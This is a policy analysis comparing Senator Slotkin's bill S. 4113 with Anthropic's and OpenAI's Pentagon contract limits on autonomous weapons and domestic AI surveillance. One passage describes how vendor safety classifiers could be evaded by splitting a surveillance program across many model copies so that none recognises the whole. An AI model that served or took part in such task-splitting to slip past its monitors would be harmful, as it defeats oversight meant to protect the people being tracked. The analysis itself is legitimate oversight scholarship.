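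A person may approve a strike while exercising little judgment. Suppose an officer approves 120 targets in an hour, or one every 30 seconds. The record would show a human decision for every strike, although the officer could hardly have checked the intelligence behind any of them. A critic could argue that the model was choosing the targets and that the officer had lost control of the selection, but the record of approvals would make this hard to prove.

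A House bill deals with this problem more directly. Axios reported in July that Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs had proposed that commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI for the first five years after enactment. This check would slow the officer down, presumably by design. Neither Slotkin's clause nor any known version of Anthropic's limit includes one. The omission is important because ranking targets is much closer than flying a drone to the intelligence and planning work Claude already does for the military.

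### Where the bill is looser and where it is stricter

The waiver is the clearest way the bill is looser than Anthropic's limit. Anthropic's limit had no equivalent, so the Pentagon would have needed the company's agreement to use Claude for a prohibited purpose. Under the bill, the Secretary, acting alone, could permit such a use after making the two findings.

The waiver's conditions nevertheless resemble Anthropic's reasoning about reliability. Slotkin's bill adds a test that Anthropic had not set for later models, requiring a system to be as reliable as trained people. However, the supplier would no longer decide when a model had reached that level. Amodei had also asked for oversight that would be needed even if the model were accurate. A waiver could remove the legal requirement for that oversight, although the Secretary would have to describe the remaining safeguards to Congress.

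The bill is stricter mainly because it covers more. Anthropic could restrict only Claude, while the bill would apply to all AI in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, whoever made it. A drone is more likely to recognize tanks with a small vision model on board than with a large language model, and Anthropic's contract did not restrict such vision models. The bill would also apply to weapons that a person supervises, which Amodei's definition leaves out, and it would write the directive's testing and review requirements into law.

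For a drone out of contact with its operator, the comparison depends largely on what "supervision" means. If it requires a person who can intervene, the bill bans the weapons Amodei refused to support, from every supplier, subject to the waiver. If it requires only an officer who approved the area and knows when the drone is due back, the bill allows the kind of weapon that Anthropic lost its contract for refusing to support.

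### The argument over flexible wording

One good reason to avoid a fixed rule is that the same clause has to cover a gun that shoots down missiles in seconds and a drone that circles for hours. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make the gun useless. American diplomats have similarly argued at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. Slotkin also had to win Republican votes. She told NOTUS that her colleagues recognized the need for "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits".

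Detailed restrictions can also make operations harder to plan. Michael complained in the podcast interview about "25 pages of restrictions" in the AI contracts he inherited, which he said ruled out battlefield management. CDR Salamander, who had worked at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul, compared such restrictions to the "national caveats" that kept some countries' troops from leaving their bases. Planners there had to remember which of the 2,500 soldiers in a district they could send to fight. Anthropic had given up all but two of its restrictions by the time the talks broke down, so the comparison fits the old contract much better than the final dispute. But it does explain why officers might prefer a general standard to a list.

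The Pentagon also has long experience with this standard. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes that year's revision of the directive as the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the working group that drafted the original. The revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." Using it in a law would let commanders continue with procedures they know.

That familiarity is also the wording's main weakness. The department has had more than a decade to decide what "appropriate" means and has never had to explain it to anyone in detail. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revised directive for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association wrote in 2026 that the standard still lacked a clear definition. An organization can reasonably keep its own internal rule flexible, but flexibility is a problem when Congress wants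 to restrain that organization, because the officials who have to obey the law would also be the first to interpret it, often in secret.

In a Responsible Statecraft article that covered both Slotkin's bill and Senator Gillibrand's, a critic named González said it was "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" military use of AI. That is mostly right about Slotkin's clause on lethal force. The clause prohibits a use only when human involvement falls below a level the bill doesn't specify, and the Secretary can lift even that prohibition. But the criticism understates the importance of the clause's second sentence, which would require specific tests and reviews.

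Slotkin could have kept the flexible standard and added a minimum. For example, the bill could require a named officer to approve each mission's target type, area and duration, and require that an operator be able to end the mission, with an exception for defense against incoming missiles and drones. Most of this wouldn't be new, because the directive already calls for weapons to stay within an area and a period that match the commander's intentions. The House bill from July has an exception for missile defense, but it requires only "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so oversight alone would satisfy it. In its June draft of the 2027 defense act, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already tried to specify more of what human judgment requires.

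## The bill's clause on surveillance compared with Anthropic's limit

The first sentence of the bill's surveillance clause, subsection (b)(2), prohibits the Pentagon from using AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people or groups in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The prohibition applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". Under the second sentence, the Pentagon may "in no event" use AI "solely" to monitor, track, profile, or target activities protected by the First Amendment or the lawful exercise of other rights.

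The Secretary of Defense could not waive either sentence, because the waiver in the U.S. Senate text covers only autonomous weapons. On paper, that makes this clause firmer than the one on lethal force. But the bill requires notices to Congress only when the Secretary grants a waiver, so it would not require the Pentagon to report how it uses AI on people in the United States.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

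The bill doesn't define "monitoring", "tracking", "profiling" or "targeting". "Profiling" is probably the broadest, since it should cover a model that compiles a file on someone who isn't being watched. Buying and storing data are not on the list, so the Pentagon could still buy the location records of every phone in Ohio. A human analyst could also search them by hand, because the ban applies only to work done by AI.

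Much therefore depends on what counts as AI. A language model that guesses who owns a phone plainly counts, because the bill's definition includes systems that make predictions. It is less clear whether simpler software does. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), filed by the two civil-liberties groups in support of Anthropic, describes a product called Locate X that U.S. Special Operations Command paid to use. The user draws a shape on a map, sees the phones inside it, and traces where else one of them has been. Pentagon lawyers could argue that such a tool only filters a table and makes no predictions.

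The phrase "individuals or groups in the United States" covers people by location, regardless of citizenship, so it protects a French student in Boston but not an American in Paris. The second sentence has no geographic limit, so it might give some protection to an American who organizes a rally in Paris.

"Articulable" is a familiar word in American policing. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court let officers stop and frisk a person if they could point to "specific and articulable facts". Slotkin's clause requires a legal basis instead of facts, and it doesn't specify how strong the basis must be, who has to approve it or whether anyone has to write it down. "Individualized" restrains the Pentagon more, because the reason must concern the particular person, so a theory that covers everyone in a database would fail. The word is harder to apply to groups. If the Pentagon has a reason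 to watch an organization, the clause doesn't specify whether it needs a separate reason for each member.

The clause applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which counters the argument that an agency may use lawfully obtained information however it likes. It covers records from data brokers, social media posts, files from other agencies and messages that the National Security Agency (NSA) picked up while spying on foreigners. The Pentagon might reply that its right to buy the data is a legal basis. That reply is weak because brokers sell everybody's records on the same terms, so the right to buy them does not depend on anything about a particular person.

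### What AI does with purchased data

The Pentagon buys a lot of this data. When the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data, it had been doing so for two and a half years, according to the ACLU and CDT brief. It kept the American records in a separate database, which its staff could search with only internal approval. The military also bought data from the company X-Mode, whose sources included a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. Five Pentagon components, including the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, have bought internet traffic records that can show which websites a person visits. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that if the government had gathered such information by traditional methods, "you'd keep it in a safe".

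A data broker's location file often has no names in it, only device numbers, coordinates and times. But a phone's location at night is usually its owner's home, and its location on weekdays is usually an office or a school. Property records or an online résumé can then supply the owner's name. Software can do this for every phone in the file and then add each owner's browsing, purchases and posts.

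Language models also make it easier to identify people and infer their traits, according to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a July 2026 Just Security article by a researcher at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Older systems mostly joined datasets through a shared identifier such as a phone number. A language model can also recognize people from what they write and how they write it. In recent studies, models matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in anonymized interviews. Models can also infer a person's politics from text that never mentions politics. An analyst can therefore start with a trait instead of a name, for example by asking who in the data is likely to attend a protest.

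The Decoder reported that the Pentagon wanted to run Anthropic's models on Americans' location data, browsing histories and credit card transactions. Each record may be harmless and lawful to own, and most privacy law applies when the government obtains a record, not when it combines that record with many others. According to the memo to staff quoted in *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*, the department would have accepted Anthropic's terms if the company had removed the words "analysis of bulk acquired data", which Amodei said "exactly matched" the scenario the company was most worried about.

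Slotkin's clause would regulate the same analysis, although it doesn't mention brokers or bulk data. It probably didn't need to, but naming them would have left the Pentagon less to dispute. OpenAI's amended contract does name commercially acquired information, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Accuracy is a separate problem. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a model scans records on 10 million people to find 100 who are planning violence, and that it correctly classifies 99% of those 100 and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 99 of the 100, along with about 100,000 people who had planned nothing, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. Analysts might still trust the flags, because models tend to sound certain. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by between 20% and 60%.

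The bill would stop the Pentagon from running such a scan, since the Pentagon has no individual reason to examine most of the 10 million people. But the bill leaves open whether a flag can serve as the legal basis for later action. If another agency ran the scan and sent over the names, Pentagon officials could argue that each flag concerned a particular person and that they could state the reason. A sentence requiring some evidence other than an AI system's output would have ruled out this argument.

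### Where the two limits differ in scope

| | Anthropic's limit | Subsection (b)(2) |
|---|---|---|
| How much surveillance | "mass" | one person is enough |
| Whom it protects | Americans, apparently anywhere | anyone in the United States |
| AI covered | Claude | all AI the Pentagon uses |
| What remains allowed | lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | surveillance with an individualized, articulable legal basis |
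| Exceptions by waiver | none known | none |

The word "mass" does not appear in the clause. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* nonetheless describes a ban on "AI-aided mass surveillance", and Slotkin's office calls the clause a ban on "domestic mass surveillance". Pentagon lawyers could quote the office's description to argue for a narrower reading, but judges start with the text. Under the text, an officer who had a model compile a file on his former wife would break the law, although Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would not have covered him.

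Americans abroad are the clearest group that Anthropic's limit protected and the bill's first sentence does not. The gap could affect many people, including troops stationed in Germany or Japan and their families. Slotkin could have closed it by adding "or United States persons anywhere", since "United States persons" is the legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents.

The bill binds the whole Defense Department, including the NSA, and its surveillance clause may be stricter on the NSA than Anthropic was. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, cite a New York Times report that the company agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Anthropic objected to its use on commercial bulk data on Americans.

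The classified material also contains many Americans' messages, including those collected under Section 702, which lapsed in June 2026 but still operates under earlier court approvals. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* notes that the main restrictions on searching this material apply when an analyst enters an American's name or email address. If an analyst instead asks a model who is organizing a protest, the model can identify an American without anyone entering a name. Slotkin's clause would require the NSA to have a reason specific to each person in the United States whom the model profiled, whichever database the messages came from. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance might have prevented the same search, but the reported offer makes that uncertain.

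The bill does not bind the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and Anthropic's Pentagon terms did not either. Both agencies buy data. A March letter from the Colorado Attorney General (2026) describes two tools that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, licensed in 2025. Webloc tracks phones within an area on a map, and Tangles compiles a kind of daily-life profile. ICE has also received taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service and Medicaid data from the health department, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). If ICE gave the Pentagon a finished profile, the Pentagon might not have "used" AI.

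### Three cases

If an Army intelligence unit bought phone location data, the bill would bar it from asking a model to identify everyone who was within half a mile of a protest. The unit may have reason to worry about the protest, but being nearby doesn't give it a reason to investigate any particular person, and the search would also include residents, reporters and people waiting for a bus. Even if someone had thrown a firebomb, the unit would have grounds to look for that person, but not to profile the other five thousand. The ban might not apply if the unit used only a map tool that listed device numbers, but it would apply once the unit asked a model to match names to those numbers.

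Anthropic's limit would most likely have barred the search as well, at least for a large crowd. For a vigil of 30 people, it is harder to say whether the search counts as "mass" surveillance. A ban on analyzing bulk acquired data would have barred the search in either case, because it would apply to the bulk data regardless of how many people attended.

The second case is a Navy investigation of a named sailor suspected of selling secrets. A judge has approved a search of the sailor's email, and the agents use a model to summarize it. Both the bill and Anthropic's limit allow this. The court order names the sailor and gives the reason for the search, and Amodei said he supported AI for lawful counterintelligence. The model can also read messages from the sailor's contacts, since those are in the account. But if the agents then had it build profiles of all 300 people in the address book, the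 bill would require a separate legal basis for each person.

Security screening is the least clear of the three. People who apply for a clearance sign a form that lets the government check their records, and the Pentagon runs automated checks on them for as long as they hold it. The form gives the department a legal basis, and each person signs individually, so AI could probably help with these checks. But a form that every applicant has to sign is arguably not individualized in any useful sense. Anthropic's public usage policy banned tracking people "without their consent", so even its broadest wording seems to have allowed screening of cleared staff.

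Visitors to a base usually haven't signed any such consent. A commander has legal authority to control who enters, but that authority is the same for every visitor. Checking a driver's license by computer against a list of wanted people may not be "profiling," but using a model to read visitors' social media and give each one a risk score almost certainly is, and the Pentagon would have to argue that asking to enter amounts to consent. The bill needed an exception for screening people who consent. Without one, cautious lawyers may halt checks that few people object to, while bolder ones may interpret "legal basis" broadly enough to allow them, which would weaken the requirement for everyone else.

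### What counts as a legal basis

The Pentagon could read "legal basis" as any law or order that permits the activity. Executive Order 12333, for example, authorizes the department to collect foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Civil-liberties lawyers would want the phrase to mean facts that connect a person to something the department may investigate. The word "individualized" supports the lawyers' reading, because a general authority to collect intelligence is not about anyone in particular.

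The ACLU and CDT brief, filed the day before Slotkin introduced her bill, gives reason to be wary of how officials read surveillance limits. It lists terms that the government has stretched in earlier surveillance laws. After 2001 Congress let the government demand business records "relevant" to certain investigations, and officials secretly decided that nearly every domestic phone record qualified because a few might prove useful. The Pentagon's 2016 manual limits the "intentional" collection of information about Americans, but the department may not regard buying a worldwide dataset as intentional. Gorski and Toomey (2026), both ACLU lawyers, complain in *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* that the executive branch often decides in secret what is lawful.

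Slotkin's wording would be harder to interpret loosely than "relevant" was, because nobody could plausibly claim an individual reason for collecting everyone's phone records. The clause also doesn't depend on intent, so a unit could not excuse itself by saying it had meant to profile foreigners.

A weak reason could still satisfy the bill, and foreign ties are the most likely source of one. Just Security notes that the Trump administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organizations, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, which gives it an opening to investigate Americans with even a remote connection to them. If a woman in Detroit once gave $20 to a charity that had worked with such a group, an official could cite the donation as a reason specific to her, but the bill doesn't specify whether that would be enough.

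Slotkin's bill does not send the question to a judge. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a separate bill with sponsors from both parties, would require an individualized warrant before agencies search databases using Americans' identifying information, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. It would also stop agencies from buying data they had not obtained through legal process. Slotkin's bill is much less demanding on both points, but it also covers searches that begin with a trait or a place and never use a name.

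### The word "solely"

The word "solely" makes the second sentence of the clause weaker than it seems. An official who uses AI to watch a protest movement can nearly always name another purpose, such as protecting a nearby base or preparing troops for a riot. If that purpose is genuine, the official is not monitoring speech "solely" for its own sake.

During the Vietnam War, an Army program used about 1,500 agents to watch antiwar demonstrators, civil rights organizations and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. The Army said it was preparing for civil disturbances that soldiers might have to put down, so a ban on monitoring protected activity "solely" for its own sake might not have stopped the program. If the Army had used AI, the first sentence of Slotkin's clause would have restricted the program more, because the Army could not have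 given an individual reason for most of those files.

The second sentence adds little to the first, which already forbids the Pentagon from profiling people in the United States without an individualized legal basis. When the Pentagon has such a basis, it usually also has a purpose besides monitoring speech, so the second sentence doesn't apply. The second sentence would matter mainly when the stated reason was a pretext or the target was an American abroad.

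Slotkin's office summarized the protection differently, and its wording is better than the bill's. The summary says people are free from government profiling "based solely on" their speech, associations or assembly. That test depends on why the government picked someone, while the bill's depends on what the government wanted to achieve. Suppose the Pentagon used AI to examine everyone who had posted criticism of a war, hoping to find the source of a leak. It would have chosen those people solely for their speech, but its purpose would be to find the leaker. The summary's wording would cover this and the bill's second sentence would not, though the bill's first sentence probably would.

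Replacing "solely" with "primarily" in the bill's ban on monitoring speech for its own sake would have made the ban much harder to evade by naming a minor second purpose. Investigators could still have read threats, which they need to do because a person planning to bomb a recruiting office may announce it online or discuss it at a political meeting. One argument for keeping "solely" is that government lawyers know the wording well, since the Attorney General's 2008 guidelines for the FBI use nearly the same phrase.

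### Whether the law already bars mass surveillance

Emil Michael and other Pentagon officials said in February that the law and the department's own policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Michael Horowitz, who presented the Pentagon's 2023 weapons directive and has since left the department, partly agreed. He told Axios that the dispute was "about personalities and politics much more than real policy disagreements" (*AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026). Dorf, a law professor, argues in *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies* that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, but he thinks Anthropic had sound reasons to want an explicit limit.

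The courts have recently moved toward Dorf's view. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain even a few hours of a person's location history from a technology company, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their phone's location (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). It would be odd if that expectation disappeared whenever the government bought the records.

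But the ruling doesn't settle whether purchases are covered. In the passage quoted by Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court describes police who "demand[ed]" the information, which a buyer doesn't do. American intelligence officials have also suggested that *Carpenter*, the Court's earlier location ruling, might not cover purchases because intelligence work is a special need, or because the seller can consent to the sale on its own. Judges might reject both arguments, but someone would first have to learn of a secret purchase and then show harm from it.

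Pentagon policy is no stricter. Under the 2016 manual's rule for publicly available information, officials need only reasonably believe that the data is necessary for one of the department's functions. A 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies calls for more protection when a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, but lets each agency decide what is substantial.

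Whether the Pentagon is right that mass surveillance is illegal therefore depends on how it defines the term. Astral Codex Ten writes that the government uses it for searching its databases en masse, but not for building them. Just Security similarly concludes that officials exclude purchased data from the definition. If they do, they can truthfully say that mass surveillance is illegal and still buy and analyze records on millions of Americans. If the term includes that analysis, the Pentagon's claim is wrong, because no statute clearly forbids it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Parnell, the Pentagon spokesman, gave no details when he asked to use Claude "for all lawful purposes".

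Even some of Anthropic's defenders did not want a company to fill this gap. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Anthropic's victory in California in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), but objected that people's privacy should not depend on "closed-door contract negotiations" and blamed Congress for failing to act. Amodei had made a similar point about bulk purchases of Americans' data, saying "I actually do believe it is Congress's job" in an interview that EFF quoted in March.

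The Pentagon would have a better case if it argued that some of this analysis is worth doing. Commercial data can reveal spies and terrorists, and foreign governments can buy it too. For example, investigators might know that somebody is passing secrets from a shipyard and want a model to find any phone that has visited both the shipyard and a certain consulate. They would have to track thousands of innocent people to find one guilty person, and they could not justify tracking any particular person in advance because they would not yet know whom they were looking for. Slotkin's clause would forbid the search, and it has no waiver they could request. They could still do the search by hand or leave it to the FBI, because the bill would not stop the FBI from using the same model on the same data.

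## OpenAI's contract and what a statute would change

Hours after Hegseth cut Anthropic off on February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days earlier, while still negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon and OpenAI had a rough framework within a day, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. Having a second supplier ready presumably made it easier for Michael to hold firm with Anthropic.

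OpenAI has published only excerpts from the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" that prohibit using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

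The contract excerpts are weaker than the red lines. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and they bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require human control over each strike, so OpenAI might have no grounds to object to a drone that had passed the directive's senior reviews and hunted tanks on its own. A State Department official described the contract as permitting "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

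OpenAI's contract originally banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and defined that limit by reference to existing law. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data.

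The amendment is a real improvement. It covers the purchased data that worried Anthropic, and because it leaves out the word "mass", it protects even a single person. But this protection depends heavily on intent. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find foreign agents in a file of phones seen near a port, and the model returns profiles of 40 Americans. The Pentagon could say it was looking for foreigners. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warns that such incidental results could "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include them.

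Altman also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract contained this term, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of intelligence work on the Iran war. He also doubted that Pentagon lawyers would count building dossiers from purchased records as "surveillance", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Nobody can check his doubts without the full contract.

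### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as contract wording. It runs its models only in the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that check how people use the model. It also places engineers with security clearances alongside military users. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model after delivery. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more practical control over a deployed model than Anthropic ever had, even though the Pentagon said it feared interference by a vendor.

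These safeguards could stop a single forbidden request, but they would probably be less effective against a large program. The Pentagon could divide the work among thousands of copies of a model, with one matching addresses and another sorting dates, so that no copy has enough context to recognize surveillance. An engineer might notice the pattern, but as Understanding AI points out, reporting a classified program could end the engineer's career or lead to legal trouble.

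Pentagon policy also conflicts with OpenAI's safety stack. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman asks which contract term prevails if OpenAI's software blocks a lawful request, and the answer is not in the published excerpts. President Trump's June order that no vendor be able to block military AI made the conflict worse, because OpenAI's ability to update a classifier on its own seems to give it that power.

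The Pentagon appears to have wanted fewer refusals from the start. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of the contract released in a public-records lawsuit called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the language, but even a draft would show that the Pentagon asked for it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

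A February 27 amendment released through the same lawsuit has a section titled "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI. That proves little, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

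### The other companies

Elon Musk's xAI also made a deal in February. Google followed in late April with a contract for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The contract reportedly includes a statement that the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no veto, according to a source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, publicly criticized the deal for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

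On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The companies are SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop, 2026). The terms may differ between companies. In July Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and an explanation of any differences. She complained that Congress had received almost no details beyond the phrase about lawful use.

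### How a new law would change these contracts

An "all lawful uses" clause permits whatever the law currently permits, so if Congress bans a use, the ban narrows every contract with that clause at once. The Pentagon and its vendors wouldn't have to negotiate anything, and the ban would apply whether a vendor had asked for the limit or opposed it.

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit buys a year of phone location records for San Diego and asks Google's Gemini model to name everyone who regularly visits a mosque. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that buying such data in bulk and analyzing it with AI is "not currently restricted by law or prohibited by law". The Supreme Court's June ruling on location histories makes this less certain but did not settle the question of purchases. Google's contract therefore probably allows the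 search today. If S. 4113 became law, the unit would need a legal basis specific to each person, and going to a mosque is not one. The search would then be illegal and fall outside Google's contract.

The same link can also loosen the limits on vendors' models. If the Secretary of Defense used the bill's waiver to permit a drone that attacks without adequate human supervision, the drone would become lawful again under the bill. Every "all lawful uses" contract would then allow vendors' models to run it, and only a vendor with its own limit could object.

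### Whether OpenAI's terms are fixed to today's law

OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must meet those standards even if the rules change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law in force when the contract was signed.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not freeze the law. The phrase "applicable law" has no date attached, and parties who want to freeze the law normally include an explicit clause. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a case about savings banks whose contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes". The Supreme Court read the phrase to include statutes that Congress passed later.

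They are probably right about the wording, but their cases don't show that the Pentagon could never make such a promise. In *Winstar*, the government was liable to the banks for damages after Congress took away the favorable accounting treatment that regulators had promised them. A promise to follow the 2023 weapons directive would not restrict Congress, since the Pentagon can always agree to be more careful than the law requires. OpenAI could have copied the directive's text into the contract and required the Pentagon to follow it regardless of later revisions.

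One published sentence cites the directive by its 2023 date and says that AI in autonomous weapons "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". Howard and Versweyveld read this as describing existing policy. A court might read "must" as a promise, but the promise would cover testing, not human control.

The disagreement matters most if the rules become looser. Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June, and if the new version required less human control, OpenAI's limit on weapons would probably become looser too. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested on a Lawfare podcast that OpenAI may have relied in good faith on current guidelines, while the Pentagon was content because it could change them.

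The wording of OpenAI's contract matters much less if the rules become stricter. In 1911 the Supreme Court let a railroad stop honoring lifetime passes it had given a couple 40 years earlier, because Congress had since banned free passes. S. 4113 would likewise bind the Pentagon whatever the contract says. On OpenAI's reading, the older rules would still apply as a minimum.

### Contract and statute as tools

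| | OpenAI's contract | S. 4113 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | OpenAI's models | all AI the Defense Department uses |
| Who might notice a breach | OpenAI's software and cleared staff | military lawyers, inspectors, congressional committees, whistleblowers |
| Who can respond | OpenAI, by blocking requests or ending the contract | Congress, inspectors, and courts if somebody can show harm |
| How it can change | by agreement, or the Pentagon can leave | by another act of Congress, plus waivers for weapons |
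| What the public can read | excerpts | the full text, but not classified interpretations of it |

The difference in coverage is probably the most important. A customer that dislikes one vendor's limits can go to another, and Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the government wanted. The Pentagon can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. According to Understanding AI, these are already good enough for many kinds of surveillance. No vendor's contract would limit a model the Pentagon trained itself, but the bill would. It would also cover the "military-tuned" versions of leading models that Vincent (2026) describes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

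The bill may not cover contractors, because it prohibits the "Department of Defense" from using AI in certain ways but doesn't mention companies that work for the department. If a contractor ran the San Diego search and delivered only a list of names, Pentagon lawyers could claim that the department had not used AI. That claim would be much weaker if the unit had ordered the search, but Slotkin could have ruled out the claim by adding "or any contractor acting on its behalf".

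A vendor may also know little about how the military uses its product. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. OpenAI should be able to see more because it runs its own models, but employees with clearances cannot publish what they see.

If OpenAI did discover a breach, its published remedy is to end the contract. Tillipman objects that termination would come after the harm. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the usual procurement rules. Under these, a vendor has only the remedies it negotiated. A vendor may also be unable to end the deal during a war. The Washington Post reported that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if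 Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

Contracts have the clear advantage of being faster to change than statutes. OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened their surveillance terms within days of a public outcry. Congress would need months at best to fix a mistake in S. 4113, such as its missing exception for people who consent to security screening. But the two sides could weaken a contract just as quickly, and the public might never find out.

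### Who would enforce the bill

S. 4113 sets no penalty, gives nobody a right to sue and names no inspector. Existing forms of oversight would still apply.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate whistleblower complaints. But the Secretary of Defense can stop an inquiry that involves intelligence or operational plans if he finds this necessary for national security, and the inspector general must then inform Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could review AI programs if it got access to them.

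Congressional committees can act only if enough members want to. Warren first wrote to Hegseth about AI contracts in March and was still asking for basic terms in July. A senator in the minority can't compel an answer on her own. A statute would let her ask whether the Pentagon had broken a particular law.

The bill creates no right to sue, but someone the Pentagon had profiled might be able to use general administrative law to ask a court to stop the profiling. Few such lawsuits would get far, because the person would have to prove harm from a secret program, and the government could try to block the case by arguing that it would expose state secrets.

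Military lawyers might do more to enforce the bill than judges would. A commander who wants to run a legally doubtful search usually asks a lawyer first, and the lawyer would have a much stronger objection if Congress had prohibited the search than if it might only conflict with a vendor's terms. If the Pentagon wrote the limits into its own regulations, it could also discipline troops who broke them. All of this would depend on the lawyers' independence.

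Slotkin could have added some enforcement by banning spending on these uses, as the 2023 nuclear bill would have done. Officials who defy such a ban can violate the Antideficiency Act, which requires agencies to report violations to the president and Congress and makes willful violations a crime.

### What the bill leaves out for vendors

The U.S. Senate text does not mention AI companies. It would not give a vendor the right to set its own limits, and it would not prevent the Pentagon from designating a vendor a supply chain risk for insisting on them. Hegseth's policy of demanding "any lawful use" could continue unchanged.

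The technology industry has asked the courts for this kind of protection. In April, four trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a national security finding. If agencies can do that, the associations' members will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The court upheld the designation in September, which gives companies that want protection more reason to ask Congress for it.

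The bill might still make such disputes rarer. A vendor worried about bulk analysis of Americans' data would have less reason to fight over its contract if the law already banned most such analysis. But the bill would not protect vendors that wanted stricter limits than it required, or that discovered a danger Congress had not considered.

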